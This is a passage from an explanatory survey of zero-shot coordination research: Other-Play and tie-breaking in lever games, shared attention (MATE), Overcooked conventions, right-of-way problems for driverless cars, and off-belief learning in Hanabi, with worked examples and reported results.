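Treutlein and colleagues found a simple game in which the assumption of a single best policy fails. In each of two rounds, two agents each pull one of two levers, scoring 1 if they choose the same lever and −1 if they don't. After the first round, each agent sees which lever the other pulled. The levers are symmetric, and Treutlein and colleagues also count swapping the agents as a symmetry, so the agents cannot rely on rules such as "pull the left lever" or "follow agent 1".

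In the first round the agents can only choose at random, so they match half the time. After a miss, they have no way to agree on whose lever to use, and their expected score in the second round is zero. After a match, they have something in common to refer to, namely the lever they both pulled. If both repeat it, they are sure to match again. If both switch to the other lever, they are also sure to match. Either policy has an expected total of

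½(1 + 1) + ½(−1 + 0) = ½.

If one agent repeats and the other switches, they always miss in the round after a match. Their expected total is then

½(1 − 1) + ½(−1 + 0) = −½.

Relabelling cannot separate "repeat" from "switch" because each agent keeps the same labels for the whole game. The lever that both agents pulled remains the same lever, whatever each agent calls it. Other-Play therefore gives both policies the same score, and chance again determines which one an agent learns.

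Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 pairs of agents with Other-Play; 51 per cent of the pairs learned one of the two policies and 49 per cent learned the other. Agents from separate runs scored −0.03 on average when paired with each other. The expected average is about zero, because matching policies score ½, clashing policies score −½, and the two cases should be about equally common.

With ten levers instead of two, the tie disappears. Agents that match in the first round and then switch have nine other levers to choose from and no way to coordinate on one, so only repeating is optimal. A designer therefore cannot assume that relabelling has removed every tie in one game just because it did so in a similar game.

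The same difficulty may explain some of the Hanabi results. SAD agents with Other-Play still scored more than eight points lower with strangers than with their training partners. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this gap may come from a fundamental problem with the method rather than from imperfect training. The code for playing the fifth card fits their explanation, but one such code does not show how much of the gap the problem causes.

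### Agreeing on how to break the tie

Treutlein and colleagues formalized the designers' task as the label-free coordination problem. Each designer receives a copy of the game with randomly shuffled labels, trains a whole team on it, and keeps one agent. The kept agents then play together in the original game. The problem is to find the learning method that gives the highest expected score when every designer uses it. Other-Play does not solve this problem if it sometimes produces "repeat" and sometimes "switch".

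Their solution adds a tie-breaking function that gives every policy a number. Each designer trains several policies with Other-Play and keeps the one with the highest number. The researchers built the function from an untrained neural network with random weights. A program first relabels the levers in each game's record by order of appearance, calling the first lever 0, the next new lever 1, and so on, so that the original labels no longer matter. The network then turns each relabeled record into a number, and a policy's number is the average over many games. Designers who start from the same random seed get the same network, so they rank the policies in the same order.

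Treutlein and colleagues proved that this extension solves the label-free coordination problem. In the two-stage lever game, agents from separate runs averaged 0.14 when each designer had two candidates to choose from, 0.48 with four, and 0.50 with eight or more. A designer with only two candidates often has two copies of the same policy, so the function can't select a different one.

They nevertheless rejected it as an answer to zero-shot coordination, because designers who share a random seed have made an arbitrary prior agreement. Treutlein and colleagues think a reasonable player would repeat a successful choice, but only 4 of the 20 random networks they tried ranked "repeat" above "switch". A person who repeated after a match would have failed to coordinate with the agents that the other 16 networks selected.

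The researchers do see uses for tie-breaking. A central authority could publish one tie-breaking function for all designers, much as a government decides which side of the road people drive on. Designers might also all choose "repeat" without arranging it, because they share a natural preference, such as for simple policies.

In other games, Other-Play does not learn a sensible policy, so no tie-breaking function can pick one. Treutlein and colleagues constructed such a game by giving one of the two agents an extra task in a third round, worth 1 point whatever its partner does. The agents are then no longer interchangeable, so a trained team can have a rule for which agent changes levers after a miss in the first round. Either agent could change after a miss, and both could still repeat or both switch after a match, which makes four incompatible kinds of team.

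Agents from separate runs of Other-Play averaged 0.90 in this game, where a well-coordinated team averages 2. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both agents to choose at random after a miss. Agents that did this, and repeated their choices after a match, would average 1.5 with both strangers and training partners. Other-Play does not learn this policy because its objective favours teams that have settled who moves. With tie-breaking and 32 candidates, separate runs averaged 1.97, but only because the designers had in effect agreed in advance which agent should give way.

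### Sharing the idea but not the code

Treutlein and colleagues proposed a stricter version of zero-shot coordination, in which designers could agree on the general idea of a learning method but not on random seeds, parameters or code. They conceded that the boundary between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and left the proposal informal.

Most experiments fall short of this standard because researchers usually train one program several times from different seeds. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, from August 2026, examines whether this has made Other-Play look better than it is. The team made 22 versions of an Other-Play program by varying the network type, number of layers, starting weights, learning-rate schedule and other details. They trained each version from eight seeds on Yokai, a cooperative game that two of them had recently helped introduce as an alternative to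 Hanabi.

Half of the versions scored below 5 in self-play, and the experimenters dropped them so that incompetent agents would not distort the results. Among the other 11, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 with one another (95 per cent confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different versions averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). In this test, agents with different code were about as compatible as agents that differed only in their seed.

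The experiment covered one game, one underlying learning algorithm and one method of zero-shot coordination. One team made all the versions, so the test was milder than one in which separate teams write their own programs from a published description. Separate teams might disagree about larger matters, such as which relabellings to treat as symmetries.

### The labels that people share

Other-Play is designed to ignore labels, but people often use them to coordinate. In Schelling's coin question, an agent that always chose heads would have matched 86 per cent of the respondents. Other-Play treats heads and tails as symmetric, and every policy scores one half when the partner's labels are random, so training gives the agent no reason to prefer heads. An agent that ended up choosing tails would have matched only 14 per cent.

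The same objection applies to the lever game. Suppose someone paints one of the 1-point levers red, and half of people then pull it, while 30 per cent pull the 0.9-point lever. An agent would earn an average of 0.5 points by pulling the red lever and 0.27 by pulling the 0.9-point lever. Other-Play would still choose the 0.9-point lever, because the paint changes neither the dynamics nor the rewards. The better choice depends on what people do, which can't be inferred from the task's symmetries.

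Hu et al. and Treutlein et al. deliberately ignore labels because they study the special case of partners who share no background that would give the options meaning. But both groups present working with people as an eventual aim, so their focus on this case needs some further justification.

One reply is that keeping the labels would not be enough to make an agent use them as people do. If the designer of the coin-naming agent went back to ordinary self-play, each training run would settle on heads or tails by chance, and the agents would still match people half the time on average. To do better, they need data on how people respond to the labels, such as the records of human play in the previous section. Hu and colleagues note that if designers could predict people's actions accurately, they could simply train an agent to respond best to those predictions. On this view, Other-Play gives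 up little compared with self-play, but it can do much worse than an agent that has good human data. Language models, discussed below, differ because they have learned many human associations from text.

Some focal points also survive relabelling. In Schelling's map with one house and many crossroads, the house stands out because there is only one, and shuffling the labels doesn't change that. The 0.9 lever stands out for the same reason. Relabelling removes the prominence that an option gets from culture and experience, as Grand Central Station did. An agent that relied on such focal points from the wrong population could do worse than one that ignored them.

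The test with 20 Hanabi players shows that an agent trained with Other-Play can work with people better than at least one strong self-play agent. But Hanabi is probably a favourable case, because its rules treat the five colours alike and give players little reason to favour one. A kitchen or a street contains many more things that people treat differently even when the differences do not matter to the task. Hu and colleagues warn that their results do not mean Other-Play will work in every task that people and agents share.

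### Shared attention when symmetry leaves nothing to choose by

If all ten levers give a reward of 1, Other-Play does no better than chance, and neither does any other method that relies only on the structure of the task. People who can see each other can break the tie by looking at the option they have in mind, watching where the other person is looking, and settling on one option together. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) gave agents a comparable ability in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*.

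They tested it first in a game with five cards, in which two agents score 1 if they pick the same card and 0 if they don't. The agents can point at cards for seven steps before making their final choice. Each sees the colours and positions shuffled differently, and neither sees where the other points. A pair that chooses at random matches one time in five.

Mutual Attention for zero-shot Teaming (MATE) builds on Other-Play. Each agent's network gives more weight to some parts of the image than to others, and these weights form an attention map. At every step, each agent receives its partner's previous map, translated into the receiving agent's own labels. An additional training term moves each agent's attention towards the objects its partner attends to now and in the following steps, with nearer steps counting more. This term requires a detector that locates the relevant objects during training.

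Over 48 training runs per method, ordinary self-play agents always matched with their training partners but matched only at chance level with new partners. Other-Play agents matched at chance level with both. MATE agents matched 87 per cent of the time with training partners and 82 per cent with new ones.

The comparison with Other-Play alone is uneven because MATE gives the agents a communication channel that the game otherwise lacks. Tests with parts of MATE removed are more informative. Without Other-Play, agents always matched with their training partners but did no better than chance with strangers, so they had evidently turned shared attention into another code that only training partners understood. Agents that could see each other's maps but trained without the additional term stayed at chance. Agents trained with an earlier method, which rewards them for attending to the same places,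 matched perfectly in self-play but only at chance in cross-play.

Benintendi and colleagues also tested an alternative to Other-Play from *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025). It uses ordinary self-play with an unusually large bonus for keeping the agents' choices random, which encourages them to treat symmetric options alike without the designer having to list the symmetries. They report that this method has the best cross-play score in Hanabi among agents that differ only in their seeds. In their tests with the card game, it never beat chance with strangers at any setting they tried.

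Two less artificial tasks gave smaller differences. In one, two agents had 50 steps to collect eight apples on a 12-by-12 grid, and both had to be at an apple to pick it up. MATE agents scored 0.46 with training partners and 0.45 with strangers, while ordinary self-play agents scored 0.36 and 0.23. Other-Play reduced the gap between training partners and strangers but also lowered the score with training partners. When several apples were equally good targets, MATE agents converged on one, while Other-Play agents each focused on their own surroundings and often failed to agree in time.

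The other task was a version of Overcooked in which only one cook can see the recipe, and the other must infer it from the first cook's actions. With unfamiliar partners, MATE averaged 132.2 points, the high-entropy method 125.3, Other-Play 116.8 and ordinary self-play 104.2. The uncertainty in the high-entropy score is about 14 points, so the first two results are too close to rank. MATE also had little shared view to use, because the cooks' fields of view overlapped in only 262 of 400 steps, and then in about 11 of 50 squares.

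Other-Play did much better here than in an earlier study by other researchers, where it averaged 47. Benintendi and colleagues attribute the gain to showing each agent a view centred on itself instead of an image with fixed coordinates. With fixed coordinates, agents formed conventions about positions in the kitchen, which shuffling the ingredients did not affect. Relabelling prevents only the arbitrary choices that the listed symmetries cover, which is also why the Hanabi agent could still use every colour hint to mean "play the fifth card".

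Benintendi and colleagues have tried MATE only with other trained agents, and they leave open whether people would understand its attention signal or find it useful. People also have no attention map to send to an agent, so the agent would need a substitute, such as eye tracking. It would also have to show its own attention in a form that people can read.

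## Who goes first, who yields and who does which job

The dinner game and the lever game reward partners for choosing the same thing. Other tasks require partners to do different things at the same time, such as when one caller has to dial while the other waits, or one cook fetches onions while the other serves. In these tasks, following the same rule can make partners fail, even if they both know it well.

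### Symmetric play orders

A play order is a rule that determines which job comes next or whose turn it is. It is symmetric if both partners follow the same rule, such as strict alternation or working down a list from the top.

Suppose two workers share a list of four jobs, and each job takes one worker one step. At each step, both choose an open job at the same time, and if they choose the same one, one of them wastes the step. They finish in two steps if one works down from the top of the list and the other works up from the bottom. If both work down from the top, they duplicate every job and take four steps, as long as one worker would take alone.

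Choosing at random gives a result in between. Let E(n) be the expected number of steps when n jobs remain. The workers pick the same job with probability 1/n and complete one job. Otherwise they complete two. For two or more jobs, therefore,

E(n) = 1 + (1/n) E(n − 1) + ((n − 1)/n) E(n − 2),

with E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1. This gives E(2) = 3/2, E(3) = 13/6 and E(4) = 8/3, or about 2.67 steps.

Only one of the workers has to choose at random to get this average, because a random choice matches the other worker's job with probability 1/n whichever job that is. An agent that chooses at random therefore averages 8/3 steps with any partner, whereas an agent that always starts at the bottom takes 2 steps with a partner who starts at the top and 4 with one who starts at the bottom. If the partner starts at the top with probability q and at the bottom otherwise, starting at the bottom takes 4 − 2q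 steps on average, which is less than 8/3 only when q is above two thirds. Starting at the top is best when q is below one third, and choosing at random is best in between. With a partner who reliably starts at the top, an agent that chooses at random takes two thirds of a step longer on average than one that starts at the bottom.

Workers who watch each other can do better. Once they have chosen different jobs, they can use that difference to decide who does what next. For example, whoever took the job higher on the list can also take the higher of the remaining jobs. Two workers who choose at random until their choices differ, and then apply this rule, need about 2.29 steps on average. But the rule is also a convention, so if one worker applies it and the other applies its opposite, both will choose the same job next whenever two are left.

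### A passage that clears only when one party goes

Suppose two parties meet at a narrow passage. At each step, each party either goes or waits, and the passage clears only when exactly one goes. They never clear it if both always wait, both always go, or both alternate in step with each other. If each tosses a fair coin at every step to decide, exactly one goes half the time, so they clear the passage in 2 steps on average.

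A fixed rule such as "the car driving uphill goes first" clears the passage in a single step if both drivers follow it. If one driver follows it and the other thinks the downhill car has priority, they either both go or both wait, depending on which of them is driving uphill. Randomising is better than a fixed rule when the parties may hold different rules, or when the rule does not distinguish between them. As with the job list, only one party needs to randomise. A driver who tosses a coin at each step takes 2 steps on average to get past a partner who always waits, or to let through one who always goes.

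The drawback is that both parties sometimes go at once. If each flips a fair coin at every step, this happens at least once before the passage clears in a third of encounters. If each goes with probability 0.1 instead, it happens in only about 5 per cent of encounters, but the passage takes 5.6 steps to clear on average. The fair coin is safe enough for two pedestrians, but too dangerous for two cars in a single-lane tunnel.

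*The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (2021) uses the name "pavement tango" for the game in which two people on a pavement keep dodging to the same side. They can remember every earlier attempt, but this helps little with only two options, because a failed attempt leaves them in the same position as before, with no untried option to agree on. More options can make memory useful. *Optimal protocols for the most difficult repeated coordination games* (2020) works through a game in which two players must pick the same one of five options. If their first picks differ, both avoid those two options and choose at random among the other three. If they differ again, both take the one option neither has picked, so they always succeed by the third round.

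### How people take turns

People who meet repeatedly can share the better role by taking turns. *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions* describes a game called the Battle of the Exes, in which two people who have just separated take their coffee breaks at the same time. Their neighbourhood has one great coffee shop and one average one. Each gets a payoff of a at the great shop or b at the average one, with a greater than b, but both get nothing if they meet. Taking turns gives each an average of (a + b)/2. They still have to settle who starts, because two people who both visit the great shop on odd days and the average one on even days will meet every day.

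People do not always learn to alternate. In *How individuals learn to take turns* (Helbing et al., 2005), pairs repeatedly chose between two routes. A player alone on route 1 gained 300 while the other, on route 2, lost 100. If both took route 1 they got nothing, and if both took route 2 each lost 200. Alternating would have given each player an average of 100 per round. Many pairs learned to do it, though often only after many rounds, and 7 of the 24 pairs never settled into it. Part of the reason may be the temptation to break the pattern rather than a failure to coordinate, because in any single round a player gets more from route 1 whatever the other does.

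*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-4, then a leading language model, in a game where two players earn more by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one. People often take turns in this situation, so the paper used an alternating program as the human-like partner, citing three earlier studies of people. GPT-4 kept choosing the option it preferred instead of taking turns. It could apparently predict the partner's alternation but did not act on the prediction.

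People sometimes coordinate without forming a lasting rule. Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, give the example of pedestrians in a busy marketplace, who avoid one another on the fly without expecting anyone to keep to a particular pattern. Even when people form a convention, they may not carry it over to the next partner. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads* (Mohan and Biro, July 2026), pairs of people played a colour-matching game taken from a study of baboons. The pairs developed arbitrary rankings of the colours, which determined what they chose whenever two colours appeared together. A shared ranking helps when partners must match, but it causes the failure in the job list example. When the researchers paired experienced players with newcomers, conventions formed faster than before, but the new pairs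 did not reproduce the experienced players' old ranking. An agent whose policy is frozen after training can work out a new convention with a new partner only if training has taught it to respond to what its partner does.

### Routes and roles in the kitchen

The simplified Overcooked kitchen became the standard setting for studying such clashes between people and agents in 2019. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built the game for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* to test whether agents trained only with other agents would do badly with people. A soup needed three onions and 20 time steps of cooking, each delivery earned 20 points, and a test game lasted 400 steps. Most of the five kitchens posed a particular problem of movement or strategy.

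| Kitchen | What the two cooks have to work out |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | How to move around a small shared room without colliding |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Who does which job, when one is better placed for onions and the other for serving |
| Coordination Ring | Which way to travel round a narrow loop |
| Forced Coordination | How to work together when neither can make and serve a soup alone |
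| Counter Circuit | Whether to carry onions round a long counter or pass them over it |

Carroll and colleagues recruited people online to play in pairs and kept between 12 and 17 games for each kitchen. They split the games into two sets and trained an imitation model on each. Agents could practise with one model and were tested with the other, which stood in for a human partner.

Some agents learned by self-play. Others learned in a population of three, in which each agent practised with the others and a modified copy of the best replaced the worst. A third group practised with the imitation model of human play. In four of the kitchens, these agents began with self-play and gradually switched to the model, because agents that started with a competent model tended to let it do all the work.

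The self-play and population agents scored very well with their own training partners, but with the human proxy they struggled to match even a plain imitation model. Agents trained with the model of human play did better. Their scores came closer to those of an agent trained with the proxy itself, which were an approximate upper limit.

#### A planner with the wrong partner

In two of the kitchens, the researchers also tested a planner, which had not learned its habits by trial and error. At each step, it computed a near-optimal plan for both cooks, took its own first step, observed what its partner did and then planned again. Two copies of the planner scored higher than two self-play agents, but the planner's score fell sharply when it was paired with the human proxy. Much of the loss seemed to arise because it planned for a partner who moved optimally, whereas people are much slower.

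A planner with an exact copy of the proxy recovered much of the loss, but one that relied on the other imitation model got stuck in loops that could last for the rest of the game. Nothing broke the repetition because the researchers had made all the players deterministic to keep the calculation manageable. The result is close to two parties at the passage repeating the same failed move.

#### Sixty people in five kitchens

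Carroll and colleagues tested the agents with 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents that had practised with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as high as the better of the other two types in the rest. Across all five kitchens, they scored significantly higher than both the self-play agents (p = 0.01) and the population agents (p < 0.01).

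These figures leave out 41 games, including many in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over the population agents was still significant, but the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Training with a human model therefore helped, but only modestly, and less than in the tests with the proxy.

The researchers' observations of play, which they present as speculation, suggest how the agents and people got in each other's way:

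- In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. An agent would wait for the person to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one.
- In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually kept to one direction of travel for each part of the job. They collided with people who came the other way, and went on colliding until the person gave way.
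- In Cramped Room, these agents always carried a soup to the counter by the same path, even with a person standing in it. People learned to keep clear.

In the last two kitchens, the agent in effect always went first, and the game continued only because the person yielded. Carroll and colleagues think the self-play agents benefited because people adapted in this way, which the proxy could not do. An agent trained with the human model was more flexible on the ring. It took the shorter path regardless of the person when it was carrying a plate to fetch soup, but when it was carrying onions it usually adapted to the person's route.

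### Whether the kitchens really require conventions

These results might have another explanation. An imitation model behaves more erratically than a trained agent, so practising with one might prepare an agent for a wider range of situations, whether or not the model resembles people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because their planners could handle any situation and still lost points with the proxy. But they conceded that practice in a wide enough set of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

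Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *OvercookedV2*, using trained agents as partners. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play, then ten more whose practice games began in situations collected from games between mismatched agents. The second ten still practised only with their own copies, so they could not settle on a convention with one another. The table gives average scores with the agents' own training partners and with agents from other runs.

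| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, own partners | Ordinary self-play, others | Varied starts, own partners | Varied starts, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens showed no real gap, and varied starts almost closed the one in Forced Coordination. Gessler and colleagues concluded that unfamiliar situations cause most coordination failures in Overcooked and that the game is a poor test of zero-shot coordination. They built new kitchens in which the cooks have to share information.

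Their conclusion fits Forced Coordination well but Coordination Ring less well. In Coordination Ring, varied starts doubled the score with other agents, but a gap of 71 points remained, down from 118. Gessler and colleagues suggest that the ring has two equally good strategies, which would fit with some agents going round clockwise and others anticlockwise. A gap of 44 points also remained in Counter Circuit.

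Agents from separate training runs may work well together and still clash with people. They did work well together in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, where Carroll and colleagues saw agents and people disagree about which pot to use. The agents may all have learned a habit that people lack. The two research teams used different programs, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Studies disagree about which kitchens are demanding. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) paired a varied population of artificial partners and found distinct clusters of playing styles in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Behaviour was more uniform in the other three kitchens, even on the ring, where Gessler and colleagues had found the largest gap. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes Forced Coordination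 as especially sensitive to roles and to conventions for handing things over. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) chose Forced Coordination, Asymmetric Advantages and a layout called Pipeline for its study with people because high scores in these layouts require the cooks to work together.

Part of the disagreement may come from assuming that a task that requires teamwork also requires a convention. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can finish a soup alone, but the layout largely determines who does which job because each cook can reach only some of the equipment. In Coordination Ring, the cooks can travel in either direction, so even competent cooks can disagree about which way to go. Experimenters studying conventions need kitchens like Coordination Ring.

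### Driverless cars and the right of way

Every day, drivers at road junctions have to work out who goes first. *A-DRIVE* (2022) defines a vehicle deadlock as a state in which each vehicle is waiting for another, and notes that human drivers get into deadlocks too. They resolve them through a mixture of traffic rules, social norms and communication.

*Google's Driverless Cars Run into Problem* (Richtel and Dougherty, 2015) describes a Google test car that had trouble at a four-way stop in 2009. The car kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely and let it through, but they kept inching forward. Both the car and the people could drive and wanted to get across, but the car relied on the written rule while the people used small movements to show who was going next.

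To address this, according to Insurance Journal's *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They Obey Laws* (2015), Google programmed its cars to inch forward at four-way stops, as human drivers do to show that they are about to go. "Driving is a social game," said Dmitri Dolgov, the program's principal engineer. Fortune (2015) also reported that Google was making its cars creep forward at stop signs. Neither report gives figures on whether the change reduced the delays.

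Yielding still caused trouble years later. Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars, and the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) summarises their findings. In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street, and the two adults wave an approaching car on. The car instead stops beside them for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car starts moving too, and they jump back onto the pavement. The researchers studied such scenes closely but did not try to measure how often they occur.

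Brown describes a similar pattern at American four-way stops in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026). A self-driving car stops and takes a long time to decide whether to go. When it does start, it sometimes starts at the same moment as another car, then stops again. Human drivers react within a fraction of a second when another car moves or slows slightly. These small differences in timing can decide who goes first, as the coin toss does at the passage. A long pause disrupts this, since other drivers may well read it as giving way. Brown's colleague Hannah Pelikan argues that stopping is therefore not always the safe choice, because human interaction has no "time-out mode".

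Two driverless cars can also block each other. In August 2026, Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* described a 21-second video of two Waymo robotaxis stopped at a junction while traffic built up behind one of them, until one turned right. Two cars following the same cautious rule could get stuck this way, but the report does not establish the cause or date of the standoff.

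Autonomous cars also stop for reasons unrelated to yielding. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars added to the congestion at junctions where the traffic lights had failed. The cars treat dark signals as four-way stops, and Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that they crossed more than 7,000 of them on the Saturday. The company says some cars were slow because they had requested confirmation that it was safe to proceed, and a spike in these requests created a backlog.

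## Signals whose meaning only the trained partners know

A driver who inches forward at a four-way stop is also sending a signal. When actions carry information like this, partners who agree on who does what can still fail because one reads a signal differently from how the other meant it.

Hanabi suits the study of such failures because its rules fix exactly how much a hint reveals. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a player whose partner points out a green card. Taken literally, the hint means that the card is green. If the two players have a convention of naming a colour only when the card can be played at once, the hint also means that the card is playable. Further conventions can build on this one. For instance, a player who doesn't play the card could be signalling that something else is more urgent.

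### How an arbitrary signal acquires a meaning

The same paper includes a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, which are equally likely, while a barrier hides it from Bob. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, remove the barrier and lose 5 points, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can then guess the animal, earning 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or end the game and earn 0.5 points.

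The light has no literal content about the pet. But suppose that early in training Alice happens to turn it on for 53 per cent of cats and 47 per cent of dogs. When the light is on, the pet is a cat with probability 0.53, so guessing "cat" earns Bob

0.53 × 10 − 0.47 × 10 = 0.6

points on average, slightly more than he gets for ending the game. Once Bob has started to guess this way, Alice earns more by turning the light on for every cat and leaving it off for every dog. Her signal becomes more reliable, which gives Bob more reason to trust it, and the pair ends up scoring 10 every time. If the initial imbalance had gone the other way, "on" would have come to mean "dog", with the same score.

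Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play. When they paired the Alice from one run with the Bob from another, the new pairs scored 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise. Their average was close to zero, less than Alice could get by ending the game herself. The mismatch does more harm here than in the dinner game because Bob confidently acts on false information.

### One hint with two readings

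Hanabi agents develop codes in the same way, but they have many more signals to use. In the clash described earlier, one agent named the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Suppose the fifth colour is blue. The first agent sees that its partner's first card is useless and points out the partner's blue cards. The partner then plays its second card, and if that card doesn't fit any stack, the team loses a life. The hint was true, so its literal content could not have revealed the misunderstanding.

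Hu and colleagues found this clash in their Other-Play experiments by having each agent play 1,000 games with its usual partner and counting how often each action followed each hint. The counts were very different for two agents that had scored badly together.

People also give hints extra meaning. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) explains that human conventions can emerge during play or come from a formal agreement. For example, hints should point to playable cards where possible, and players should discard cards they know nothing about from oldest to newest. A sensible newcomer might work out why a group would adopt either rule, but there is no reason to link the fifth colour with the first card.

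### Off-belief learning

In self-play, Bob bases his beliefs about the pet on how his training partner actually behaves, which gives the light its meaning. Off-belief learning breaks this connection by training a policy π₁ as though a fixed base policy, π₀, had taken all past actions, while assuming that π₁ will take all future ones.

In the simplest case, π₀ acts at random. A random Alice turns the light on equally often for cats and dogs, so Bob learns nothing from it and does best to end the game for 0.5 points. If Alice removes the barrier, he sees the pet whatever her reason. Alice can expect 0.5 points from using the light, 1 from ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier. In the experiment, off-belief agents from separate runs all chose to remove the barrier, and they scored 5 both with their own partners and with agents they had not trained with.

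What agents assume about their partner's future actions also matters. An older approach, cognitive hierarchies, starts with the best response to a partner who acts at random throughout the game. That partner would still choose at random after seeing the pet, so spending points to remove the barrier would be a waste. Agents trained this way ended the game for 1 point.

More exactly, let h be everything a player has observed and done so far, and let B₀(h) be the distribution of hidden states that would follow from h if everyone had used π₀. The value of an action a is

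Q(a | h) = E over s ~ B₀(h) of [score from taking a in state s and following π₁ afterwards].

The new policy chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a | h)/T). When T is small, it nearly always takes the best action, and it gives equally good actions equal probabilities.

If the players move in turn, these rules determine exactly one policy for each π₀ and T. Nothing follows the last move, so its values depend only on B₀, which π₀ fixes in advance. The policy for the last move then determines the values for the move before it, and so on back to the start. Self-play has no such starting point, because each player's beliefs depend on a policy that is still changing.

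The method does not help with ties like the one in the dinner game, where both players choose at the same time. In that case it is identical to self-play and could settle on either restaurant. Hu and colleagues suggest putting simultaneous moves into an artificial order and hiding the first move from the second player. This makes the policy unique, but if both restaurants are equally good, each player picks one at random.

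#### Redrawn hands and higher levels

Hanabi has far too many possible deals for a program to calculate these beliefs exactly in every situation. Hu and colleagues instead trained one network to predict a player's hidden hand from the record of the game, assuming everyone had played at random. While training the policy, the program repeatedly used this network to draw an imaginary hand. It applied the player's chosen action to that hand, simulated the partner's reply, and adjusted the policy according to the result. In the real game, a blue hint may always have come with a useless first card. The redrawn hands don't preserve that pattern, so the policy cannot learn to exploit it. Hu and colleagues note that ordinary self-play agents would still develop conventions even if they were given these literal beliefs as an extra input.

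Repeating the process lets agents draw some meaning from their partners' actions again. A level-1 agent treats past actions as random, a level-2 agent treats them as the choices of a level-1 agent, and a level-3 agent treats them as those of a level-2 agent. Since level-1 agents share useful facts, a level-2 agent can take a hint as some evidence that the card is worth playing. If its partner avoids an action that looked beneficial, the level-2 agent can also infer that the partner probably saw a problem with that action.

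In the pet game, the higher levels began to differ between training runs, although in theory each level is unique. Some situations came up so rarely that the networks learned them poorly, and the errors grew with each new level.

#### Results with strangers and with people

Hu and colleagues trained five agents at each of four levels in Hanabi and measured their average scores out of 25 with several kinds of partner. The rank-hint partner was an Other-Play agent that named a card's rank to ask its teammate to play it. The colour-hint partner had learned to name the card's colour instead, because the researchers gave it an extra reward for colour hints early in training. The human clone was a model trained to imitate the play in games from an online platform.

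| Off-belief level | Own copies | Separate runs | Rank-hint partner | Colour-hint partner | Human clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores about three points less than level 4 because its players wait until they know enough about a card. They knew both the colour and rank of more than 60 per cent of the cards they played. However, their scores barely drop when they play with agents from other runs. Level 4 also works well with strangers, whereas Other-Play agents with the same network design averaged 21.77 with strangers and only 8.55 with the human clone.

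However, the higher levels favour some conventions over others. From level 2 to level 4, scores rise by three points with the colour-hint partner and fall by a point and a half with the rank-hint partner. Separate runs agree because they all derive the same conventions from the same starting point, but a partner from outside those runs may use different ones. Hu and colleagues' agents also came from one program, and *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* leaves open whether off-belief agents would still agree if separate teams wrote the code.

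Off-belief agents have scored lower with people than with human proxies, which are models of human players. In a 2021 competition at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, 21 people played two games with each of seven agents, including an off-belief agent. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that an agent called Cyclone averaged 16.5 points with people, 4 more than the off-belief agent. The off-belief agent therefore averaged about 12.5, well below the 21.04 that Dizdarević and colleagues later measured with human proxies. The two tests used different players and perhaps different versions of the agent, so the proxies may not explain the whole difference.

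Hu and colleagues also name two human habits that the method does not reproduce. People discard cards in a deliberately predictable way, which protects them when they are unsure what their partner believes, and they adapt to a partner during the game.

### The convention gap

Scores reveal that partners have misunderstood each other but not which signals they misread. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, proposed a more direct measure. Whenever someone plays a Hanabi card, a program calculates the probability that the play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards that the player can see. The convention gap is the average of these predicted probabilities minus the share of plays that actually failed:

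gap = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ.

Here N is the number of plays, pᵢ is the predicted probability of failure for play i, and yᵢ is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded. A positive gap means players failed less often than the literal content predicts.

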